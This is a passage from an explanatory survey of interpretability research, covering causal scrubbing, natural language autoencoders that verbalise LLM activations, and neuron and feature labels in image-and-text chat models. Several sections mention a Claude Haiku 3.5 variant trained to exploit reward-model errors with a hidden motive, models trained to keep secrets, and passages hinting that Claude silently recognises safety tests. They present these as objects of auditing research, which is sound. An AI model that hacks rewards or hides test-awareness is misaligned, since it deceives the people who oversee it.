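The agent also has to be competent. Oikarinen ran MAIA with GPT-4o as the agent on neurons from the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. On the first attempt, it produced no description for about 10 neurons in ResNet-50 and 20 in ViT-B-16. Some other image-and-text chat models did not work as the agent at all, because they lost track of the images in a long prompt or wrote code that failed to run.

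### Replacing components with what their descriptions predict

Removing or amplifying a component shows whether its description is roughly right. A stricter test is to keep only what the description says about the component, replace everything else, and see whether the model still works. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a general procedure for this:

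1. Write down which parts of the model matter for some behaviour, what each one represents, and how they depend on each other.
2. Run the model on an input. Replace the activation of each part that matters with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those for which it should represent the same thing.
3. Replace the activation of each part that supposedly doesn't matter with its activation on any random input.
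4. Do this all the way back through the model, repeat it for many inputs, and compare the average performance with the original.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example in which a model takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that one part of the model checks whether the first number is greater than 3, a second part checks the same for the second number, and the third number doesn't matter. If so, the first part's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If performance falls after many such swaps, the hypothesis has left out something the model uses.

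The team prefers random swaps to mean ablation because an average may be unlike any activation the model normally produces, and because averaging removes variation the model may rely on. This matters less for the location-head experiment because Gandelsman and colleagues averaged only direct effects, so no later layer received the unusual values.

We can apply the same idea to the dog-and-hydrant neuron by shuffling its activations among the photographs that fit a label, and separately among those that don't. For each label, the table shows how often, on average, the neuron would still fire on the 60 dogs and 40 hydrants that originally activated it.

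| Label | Still fires on dogs | Still fires on hydrants |
|---|---|---|
| terriers | 31% | 9% |
| dogs | 86% | 4% |
| dogs or fire hydrants | 83% | 83% |
| outdoor scenes | 17% | 17% |

The label "dogs" will do well if CLIP uses the neuron only to recognise dogs, even though the label misses 40 of the 100 firings. If CLIP uses the neuron to recognise hydrants, the label will fail, because almost all the information about hydrants is gone. The test therefore measures completeness only for a behaviour chosen beforehand.

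A wrong label can also pass the test. "Photographs without dogs" sorts the pictures into the same two groups as "dogs", so shuffling activations within each group would give the same result for either label. Redwood Research acknowledges that the procedure tests only whether the grouping is right, so it can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Setting the neuron to the value a reader predicts from the label would catch this mistake, because the reader would predict high values for the wrong pictures.

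Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers, a language model and a model that classifies whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Their hypothesis for the second model included the claim that a particular head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Claims like this are precise enough to compute for any input. TextSpan's texts for one CLIP head include "Vibrant urban energy", which is too vague to compute, so someone would have to judge how much of it each photograph contains.

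A second model could make these judgements, but a good result might then reflect that model's ability rather than the description's accuracy. If a late component in CLIP were labelled "the main object in the picture", a strong image model could identify the object and keep accuracy high, whatever the component really did. Comparing the outputs with CLIP's own, including its mistakes, would make this easier to notice than measuring accuracy alone.

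The tests on CLIP have not gone this far, because they rebuilt heads and neurons from texts but took the strengths for each image from the network itself.

Oikarinen and Weng replaced neurons in ResNet-50 with values predicted from weighted descriptions, but this did little better than fixing each neuron at its average. They replaced only one neuron at a time, so errors from different neurons could not add up.

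## Can an activation be rebuilt from a written description alone?

In language models, much of an activation can be rebuilt from a written description. A method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 trains one model to describe an activation in a passage of text and a second model to rebuild the activation from that passage. The rebuilt activations recover 60% to 80% of the variance. Unlike the reconstructions of CLIP's heads and neurons, they are made from the text alone. The passages contain many false claims, because training rewards a passage for how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, whether or not the passage is true.

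### A writer and a reader

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the pair of models a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Both models start as copies of the language model under study, which stays unchanged.

The *verbalizer* gets a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. One token (word-piece) in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its vector with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets, fewer than 500 tokens in total.

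The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passage inside another fixed prompt, and a learned map turns its internal state at the last token into the rebuilt activation, ĥ.

However, the reconstructor starts as a copy of the model under study, so it already responds to text in much the same way, and training adapts it further to the verbalizer's passages. A person reading the same passage would have neither advantage.

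### Warm start, reward and penalty

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, since it has never met a late-layer activation in the place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start:

1. Cut texts off at random points and record the model's activation at the last token.
2. Give the same texts to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next.
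3. Train the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the lists.

Claude Opus 4.5 writes its lists from the text alone, so they are guesses about what the other model computed. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases into the passages.

Reinforcement learning follows. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several passages, and each passage z earns

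reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Suppose the verbalizer writes four passages about one activation, h, and the reconstructions from them have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average error is 0.3, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write passages like the first and less likely to write passages like the last. The same training step also adjusts the reconstructor so that its output is closer to h.

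This reward doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To preserve the writing style, training also subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from a reference. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reference is the verbalizer after the warm start. Training therefore balances better reconstruction against staying close to that version's writing style, which keeps passages fluent, but the penalty doesn't check whether they are correct.

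### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and report

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and full training 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

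A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Because the formula uses squared distances, the typical error is √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average. The score also doesn't reflect the activation's original length, which the scaling removed.

The part of an activation that a description misses may be important even if it accounts for little of the variance. Suppose a text's topic and style account for 70% of the variance and the answer the model is about to give accounts for 1%. Adding the answer to a description that covers only topic and style raises its score from 0.70 to 0.71. Training therefore gives little reward for including the answer, although it may be what an investigator wants to know.

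Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, found a real case in which the passage left out information that was in the activation. He independently developed nearly the same method for the middle layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, with passages of up to 128 tokens. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. For vectors of length 1, that makes the average squared error about 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The variance of such vectors can't exceed 1, so the variance explained is at most about 0.6. When the model read expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", the passages mostly contained numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, found the first digit of the answer every time for problems of medium difficulty.

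Each NLA also reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer can affect what its descriptions mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, a system that scores a chatbot's answers. Passages from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned these errors. Passages from an NLA two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned particular habits that the errors had encouraged.

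Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, saw the same thing in Qwen3-8B. They trained their baseline NLA on layer 24, then tested it on versions of the model trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, it revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer's activation, which it had never trained on. They then built a variant that reads 28 layers at once but still rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit.

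### Do better reconstructions make more informative passages?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested the passages on five tasks with known answers. In one, a judge model reads a passage and answers questions about the text that produced the activation. Performance rose during training on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on the questions about the text went from 83% to 86%.

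The researchers point out that a model that read the original text would do well on all five tasks, so these results don't show that the passages add anything to the text. To look for cases where they do, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the request. With nearly every wording, the model was more accurate when it read passages about its own activations than when it read the document.

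So the passages can reveal information that the model doesn't give when asked. But the verbalizer is also a capable language model. If it can infer roughly what the text was, it may also infer things about the writer from that text, and a reader can't distinguish these inferences from information that was in the activation. Chalnev raises this problem for mathematics, where the verbalizer could solve a problem itself while appearing to report a solution from the activation.

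Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the passages became worse at indicating a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to mathematics problems. One explanation they give is that such information contributes too little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with details that contribute more.

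Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested activations that no text had produced. They took the activations for three words, such as "king", "man" and "woman", calculated king − man + woman, and gave the result to the verbalizers of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The passages named the expected fourth word, here "queen", in 80% to 87% of cases, and almost never named the subtracted word. Among analogies in which the third word alone never led to the target, the rate was still 77% to 82%. The passages therefore depend on the direction of the vector in a fairly orderly way, and the verbalizer isn't just recalling a familiar text.

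The two halves of an NLA could develop a private code that uses ordinary words with different meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction accuracy dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the normal meaning of the words. Accuracy fell a lot when they rewrote passages to remove contradictions, which suggests that even contradictory statements can contain information the reconstructor uses.

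### Steering a model by editing a passage

If a passage describes an activation correctly, editing the passage should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The passage for the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme.

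The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the passage, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They rebuilt activations from both versions and took the difference, Δ. They then changed the model's own activation at the line break to

h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. At sufficient strength, the endings in "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. Steering worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or incoherent.

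Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment reduces this worry. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the passages, and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

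Steering leaves most of the original activation in place. Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited passage is a harder test, closer to the replacement tests on neurons. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

### How much of a passage is false?

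One of Bazzani and Mossing's examples is an announcement from Cornell University's Korean language programme. The baseline NLA's passage correctly covers Korean classes, students and raising awareness, but it places the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check claims in passages about Opus 4.6, and also found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text, and claims that recurred in the passages for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading for repeated themes and not relying on single details.

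*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four released NLAs. One judge read only the passage and answered questions about the original text, or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge split the passage into claims and compared each with the original text.

| Model explained | Layer | Questions about the text | True continuation found | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the passage these claims fill |
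|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 79% | 98% | 93% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 85% | 97% | 83% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 86% | 98% | 76% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 83% | 99% | 76% | 57% |

A reader can nearly always match a passage with the right continuation, even though at least three-quarters of its claims lack support in the text. The figures probably overstate how many claims are false, because a claim counts as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. Such a claim could still correctly report what the model expected to come next. The test also doesn't check whether claims about the model's own processing are true, which are the claims investigators care about most.

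One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how a false claim can still help the reconstructor. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the surnames share most of their letters with "Grizzell". Together, the wrong names may well lead the reconstructor closer to the right activation than a cautious phrase such as "a singer's real name" would.

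The evidence on whether training increases false claims is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Better reconstruction did not make the passages more truthful in either study.

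Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used it throughout training, the passages made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For the Cornell announcement, the passage from this training referred to an academic event in a "likely university setting". Similarly, changing a neuron's label from "terriers" to "outdoor scenes" avoids one kind of error by saying less. Adding the judge only for a final 50 steps substantially improved accuracy with little extra vagueness, but the passages became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

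### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows that a passage contains enough information to identify the activation, but could never show that the passage is faithful. A passage can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Someone might describe a state in two parts, first that it occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the first part alone, in which case deleting the second wouldn't lower the reward. Even if the second part does shift the rebuilt vector, the reward depends only on where the vector ends up. A false account of the state's purpose would earn the same reward as the true one if the reconstructor placed both in the same region.

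In Chalnev's test of 1,000 activations, the activation rebuilt from a passage was closer to its own original than to any other 95.7% of the time, and the original was among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Yet the passages often kept the outline of a text and changed who and what was in it. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one passage had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev says the retrieval result mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to passage and back works, and doesn't show that the descriptions are good.

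However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim from a passage tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what a state is for. They add that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than truth. The trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims.

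The steering experiments are a stronger reply, because words about the model's plan or its reward changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept the results but say the support comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the results allow a weaker reading, in which the vector made by turning "reward" into "penalty" might act like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalized. The model would respond to such an instruction whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a record of the prompt or a leaning towards even numbers.

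The score alone seems to provide little evidence about purpose, but the passages don't seem arbitrary. Judging by the paraphrasing tests, the reconstructor is a language model that mostly interprets words in their normal sense, so a passage on the wrong subject will usually lead to the wrong activation. The reward therefore encourages accurate themes, but it does much less to encourage accurate details and perhaps almost nothing to encourage accurate claims about why the model is in a certain state.

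Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the score as proof either. They use passages to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the passages referred to Russian long before the answer began. The team suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

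NLA passages are harder to verify when there is nothing to check them against. For example, they sometimes suggest that Claude recognizes a safety test without mentioning it in its answer. The researchers compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from recognizing a test, and rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. The passages mostly changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way, so the comparisons show that some state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is the model's belief that it is being tested.

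Models with a planted secret allow a partial check, because the researchers know the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that an AI agent equipped with an NLA identified the hidden motive of the altered Haiku 3.5 in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. With other tools, the agent succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is decent evidence that the passages are useful, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation.

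Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers report the two parts of a passage separately, and treat claims about purpose as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The NLA can help test a claim by rebuilding the activation from an edited description. If editing the claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score is no evidence for that claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. They would still need to interpret the result carefully, because a vector for "mouse" could make a model write about mice even if it had never planned to write about rabbits.

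Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, get a vector from words without training a writer and a reader together, so the two can't adapt to each other's mistakes. They put a phrase such as "black hole" into a fixed prompt and combine the model's activations on the words that follow. Swapping one concept's vector for another's shifted the model's answers towards the new concept. The method handles short phrases but not whole passages.

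### Information the reward can't see

Lek and colleagues point out another limit that would apply even to a perfect reconstructor. It has to output a single vector, so if several activations fit a passage, the best output points along their average, μ, and the expected squared error is 2 − 2‖μ‖.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. With no passage, the average is zero and the expected error is 2. A passage that correctly narrows this to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but east and west also average to zero. The error is therefore still 2, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a passage that is true and informative.

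Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the passage and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either east or north, a passage that rules out north now improves the reconstruction. In tests on three language models, this kept most of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects. But the reconstruction no longer depends on the passage alone, because part of the activation reaches the reconstructor directly. Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that this reward doesn't require the passage to be true either.

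### Quoting the text instead of describing the activation

The easiest way to rebuild an activation would be to copy out the text that produced it. The reconstructor is a version of the same model, so it could process that text and arrive at nearly the same state. The score would be almost perfect, but the reader would learn only what the text already contains.

Anthropic's NLAs can't copy a whole text, because their passages are shorter than the texts, but they sometimes quote sentences word for word. Bazzani and Mossing found more copying in a variant that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions and rebuilds the last one. It explained about 80% of the variance. On average, its passages contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline.

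Bazzani and Mossing then trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each text, with no passage. It scored 0.64, so a short quotation alone can score within the range Anthropic reports for its trained NLAs. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that an NLA's score should be judged against a short quotation's score, not just against zero. The variant's score of 0.8 does show that its passages contain information beyond those 12 tokens. The variant also did about as well as the baseline on most other evaluations, and Bazzani and Mossing don't regard the copying as a serious problem yet.

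A description can also copy text by paraphrasing it, which a count of copied tokens wouldn't detect. *Activation oracles*, which answer questions about activations, have a similar weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls it "text inversion", where the oracle recovers nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it instead of reporting anything deeper. Chalnev suspects that the reward encourages text inversion, and says the passages are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

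### Image activations

All of these results come from language models processing text. Claude and Gemma 3 also accept images, but their NLAs were trained on activations from text. No one appears to have published an NLA trained on image activations, whether from CLIP or a chat model.

The closest work, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), starts with the attention heads that chat models use to read printed words in pictures. It uses the subspace these heads extract to translate the vectors for image patches into words, even where the vectors first enter the language model. Adding and subtracting vectors in that subspace made Qwen3-VL-2B describe an ant as an iPod, which shows that the model uses this information. But the method never rebuilds a vector from the words, so it doesn't measure how much the words leave out.

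CLIP's image encoder can't serve as its own verbalizer or reconstructor because it can't read or write text. The language model inside a chat model can do both, so the method could probably carry over, with descriptions of pictures replacing the text summaries in the warm start. Researchers could check many of the claims in the verbalizer's passages by looking at the picture. A passage could still list what the picture shows, but it couldn't quote the picture word for word.

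## What has been shown for models that answer questions about images?

Researchers have described image tokens, neurons, learned features and attention heads in words, in chat models that accept images. The descriptions often match the picture, and changing the parts of the model they describe can change the answer in the expected way. But labels for single neurons have been poor predictors of the neurons' activity, with average correlations between 0.15 and 0.24. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a chat model's behaviour a full set of descriptions accounts for.

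### No single image vector

The methods used on CLIP compare parts of a single image vector with texts. A chat model never produces such a vector. Its language model receives the image as a series of tokens, each covering a small part of the image, and attention heads collect information from these tokens as the model writes its answer. The information they collect depends on the question and on the words already written.

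Researchers can still calculate a component's direct effect on the next word by applying the model's last step to it, as VocabProj does in language models. But this gives words or pieces of words, not sentences like "a photo taken in the desert".

Image tokens pose a further problem because nothing in the usual training directly requires their vectors to resemble words. The training error is calculated only on the words of the caption (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *LatentLens*).

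### Reading image tokens as words

The simplest method, the *logit lens*, applies this last step to an image token's vector after any layer and takes the highest-scoring vocabulary items as the description. Neo and colleagues applied it to image tokens in 2024. According to *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, they and several other early teams concluded that image tokens align with language only from the middle layers onwards.

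Later results suggest that the method missed words that other methods can find. To compare image tokens with words in context, Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through the language model and stored the vector of every word at eight layers. For each image token, they looked up the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. One patch of a building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, where the context shows that the word means floors.

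GPT-5 judged the five best words for each token, using the image with the relevant region marked. It counted a token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the region, was related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. Its judgments agreed fairly well with people's (Cohen's kappa was 0.68). The table gives averages over 15 models and all the layers studied.

| Method | What it compares image tokens with | Interpretable tokens |
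|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | vocabulary items as they enter the language model | 32% |
| Logit lens | vocabulary items as they leave it | 24% |
| LatentLens | words inside captions, at several layers | 68% |

Image tokens in the earliest layers were most similar to representations of caption words in the middle layers, such as 8 to 16. This may explain why comparing image tokens with the model's input or output vocabulary worked poorly. Most tokens were interpretable even in models whose image encoder was DINOv2, which was trained without text.

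The 68% figure measures whether the words fit the picture, not whether they fit the model's representation of it. The two can differ, as when SpLiCE gave "doll" for photographs of kimonos. The scoring is also lenient, because only one of the five words has to be suitable, and it doesn't measure how much of the token's vector the words account for.

### Heads that read text, and much else

Work on text-reading heads gives stronger evidence, because the researchers also used the words to change what the model saw. They placed random English words on ImageNet photographs and asked four chat models to transcribe them. They then applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and measured the average probability of the correct word. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages left the models unable to do the task, while replacing the same number of random late heads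 did less damage.

These heads do more than read text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers". In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the two highest-scoring heads attended to a subtitle when the model had to transcribe it, but to a cartoon mouse when the model was asked which animal the picture showed. The label "text-reading head" is therefore too specific, and testing only transcription would not have revealed this.

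To read any image token, the researchers added up the matrices of the chosen heads:

L = Σ W

word scores = U × norm(L × h)

Here h is the image token's vector, norm is the model's final rescaling step and U is the matrix that scores every item in the model's vocabulary. Each W determines what a head passes on from a token it attends to, so multiplying by L is like making all the chosen heads attend to that token at once. This *verbalization lens* produced suitable words from the layer where image tokens enter the language model. It also detected almost perfectly whether a photograph contained a given object. Judged by LatentLens's method, it did about as well as LatentLens on most models and 40.5 points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

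It was much worse at showing where an object was. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the regions it marked had an average overlap of 0.19 with the true outlines, compared with 0.16 for the logit lens. The researchers suggest that models store some general information about an image in arbitrary tokens, so a word read from one patch can correctly describe the image but not that patch.

To replace one concept with another, they ran the lens backwards. If u is the row of U for a word, an approximate inverse of L turns it into a direction v in the image tokens. Every image token h then becomes

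h − λ × v(old) + α × λ × v(new)

where λ is how strongly the old concept is present in that token and α sets the strength of the new one. Where the old concept is absent, λ is close to zero and little changes. On 256 ImageNet photographs, this changed captions more effectively than using the rows of U directly.

The edited captions also show how much a single word leaves out. After the researchers replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described the iPod as glossy and reddish-brown, like the ant. After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver made to look like a full-sized car, because the wheels, licence plate and driver were still there. The words "ant" and "tractor" named something the models used, but the models mostly stored the color and parts in other directions.

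### A dictionary for one word

Instead of looking up words for one token at a time, researchers can learn a set of directions and then label them. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, did this separately for each of eight common words, including "dog", "bus" and "cake". They mainly studied a captioning model that combines CLIP's image encoder with OPT-6.7B, a language model from 2022. For "dog", the procedure is:

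1. Collect images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog".
2. Record the running vector in the last layer at the point where the model produces the word.
3. Put these vectors side by side in a matrix Z, and find 20 directions (the columns of U*) and non-negative weights V that make Z ≈ U* × V, with a penalty that keeps most weights small or zero.
4. Label each direction with the five images that have the largest weights on it, and with the words that score highest when the direction goes through the model's output matrix.

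The images show what activates a direction, and the words show its effect on the output. If the images all show dogs on beaches and the words include "sand" and "surf", the labels support each other. But the words are only a selection, because Parekh and colleagues take the 15 most likely tokens, then drop common words like "the" and anything that isn't an English word of at least three letters. In the Qwen models, the verbalization lens often produced Chinese words, some more precise than the English ones. One Chinese word for a mobile phone matched only the mobile phone in a picture, while "phone" also matched a landline.

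A dictionary like this can be complete only for a very narrow behaviour, because it covers one word and only images on which the model used that word correctly. It leaves out, for example, whatever makes the model output "dog" for an image without one. Parekh and colleagues aim to describe the model's representation and leave explaining its output to other methods.

### Neurons that respond to images, words or both

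Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested labels for individual neurons in two open chat models. Most of their results come from LLaVA 1.5, which has 352,256 neurons in the MLP blocks of its language model. They ran it on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and, for each neuron, kept the 50 examples that activated it most.

They first sorted the neurons by the type of input each responds to. After scaling each neuron's activations to a range of 0 to 10, they counted an example as visual if more than four image tokens scored above 2, and as textual if more than two text tokens scored above 3. An example could be both or neither. They classified a neuron as visual if its examples were mostly visual, and defined the other types the same way.

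| More than 80% of examples are | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| visual only | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| textual only | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| both (multi-modal) | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| neither (unknown) | 5.7% | 12.8% |

About 70% of the neurons in each model pass none of these cut-offs, so the four types are better seen as extremes of a range. Visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multi-modal neurons in the late ones. The multi-modal neurons usually responded to the same thing in images and text. One was active on doughnuts in the picture and on the word "doughnuts" in the description.

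GPT-4o then labelled each neuron from five examples. For visual neurons, these were images in which only the patches that activated the neuron were clearly visible. GPT-4o labelled one neuron "things related to indoor settings or rooms" when given five ordinary photographs, but "things related to lamps" when the images showed which patches were active.

Xu and colleagues scored each label by using it to predict activations, as in earlier simulation tests on language models. GPT-4o could do this for text but couldn't locate objects precisely enough in pictures, so they gave each label to Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes. Patches inside the outline got a predicted activation of 1, and all others got 0. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. They tested 800 clear-cut neurons of each type and compared labels written from strongly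 activating examples with labels written from random examples.

| Neurons | LLaVA, strong examples | LLaVA, random examples | InternVL, strong examples | InternVL, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multi-modal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

These scores are low, especially since the test used only pictures and texts from each neuron's top 20. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for at most about 3% of the variance. For visual neurons, labels based on the most relevant pictures were only slightly better than labels based on random ones. The visual neurons that Xu and colleagues illustrate score between 0.31 and 0.66, so they are far from typical.

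Some of the error may come from the simulator. An outline can't show that a neuron responds more strongly to faces than to hands, and a label such as "scenes depicting groups of people gathered together" doesn't name an object with clear edges. Testing the simulator on neurons with known labels, as researchers did with CLIP-Dissect on image classifiers, would show how much of the error it causes.

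Other errors must come from the labels. One visual neuron responded to both people and brackets, and one multi-modal neuron responded to both doughnuts and carrots. A one-sentence label based on five examples can easily leave out one of the two concepts.

A complete description of the model would also have to cover the unknown neurons, because the model uses them. Xu and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be redundant, since they respond weakly to everything, but removing the clearest 3.2% of LLaVA's neurons in this group lowered its accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 64.1%, and removing 14.6% lowered it to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy further, to 62.9% and 54.3%, so the unknown neurons matter less than average.

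### Labels for learned features

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to LLaVA-MORE, a chat model built from the language model Llama 3.1. The researchers took autoencoders already trained on Llama 3.1 and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE. Autoencoders trained on text tokens left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained, while those trained on image tokens left 3.7%. Both figures are low, but Naghashyar and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders don't give a complete decomposition. Their later steps use only the text-trained autoencoders.

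Much the same team extended this to three chat models. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, looked for features that training on images had changed, and then for those that fired more often on a particular kind of question, such as questions about where things are. They labelled these features automatically:

1. Choose up to five of the examples that activate the feature most.
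2. Ask GPT-4o mini for one short sentence that completes "this neuron activates for".
3. Show the model the label with new examples that activate the feature, mixed with random questions about pictures, and ask which ones match.
4. Calculate the F1 score from its answers.

One label, "facing direction relations", scored 0.8. Adding heatmaps of the most important attention heads typically raised F1 by about 0.2. Some of that gain may come from easier matching, since the model also received the heatmaps when it judged the examples.

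This check can catch a plainly wrong label, but it reveals little about completeness, for the same reasons as detection scoring. If the new examples also activate the feature strongly, they can't show what else activates it. Random questions also rarely include near misses, such as people standing side by side, so a label like "two people" might score as well as "facing".

The labels also cover very little of the model. For spatial questions, the search narrowed about a million features in LLaVA-MORE to 711, and 416,000 in PaliGemma 2 to about 1,400. Batra and colleagues use the labels only as a qualitative check.

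Their main evidence comes from deleting one feature's direction from the text tokens at every layer, then testing the model on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations. For the top features, accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 15 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on general questions barely changed. Removing random features lowered accuracy by about half a point. So these features affect answers about space, at least on the questions that activate them most, which are the ones the researchers used.

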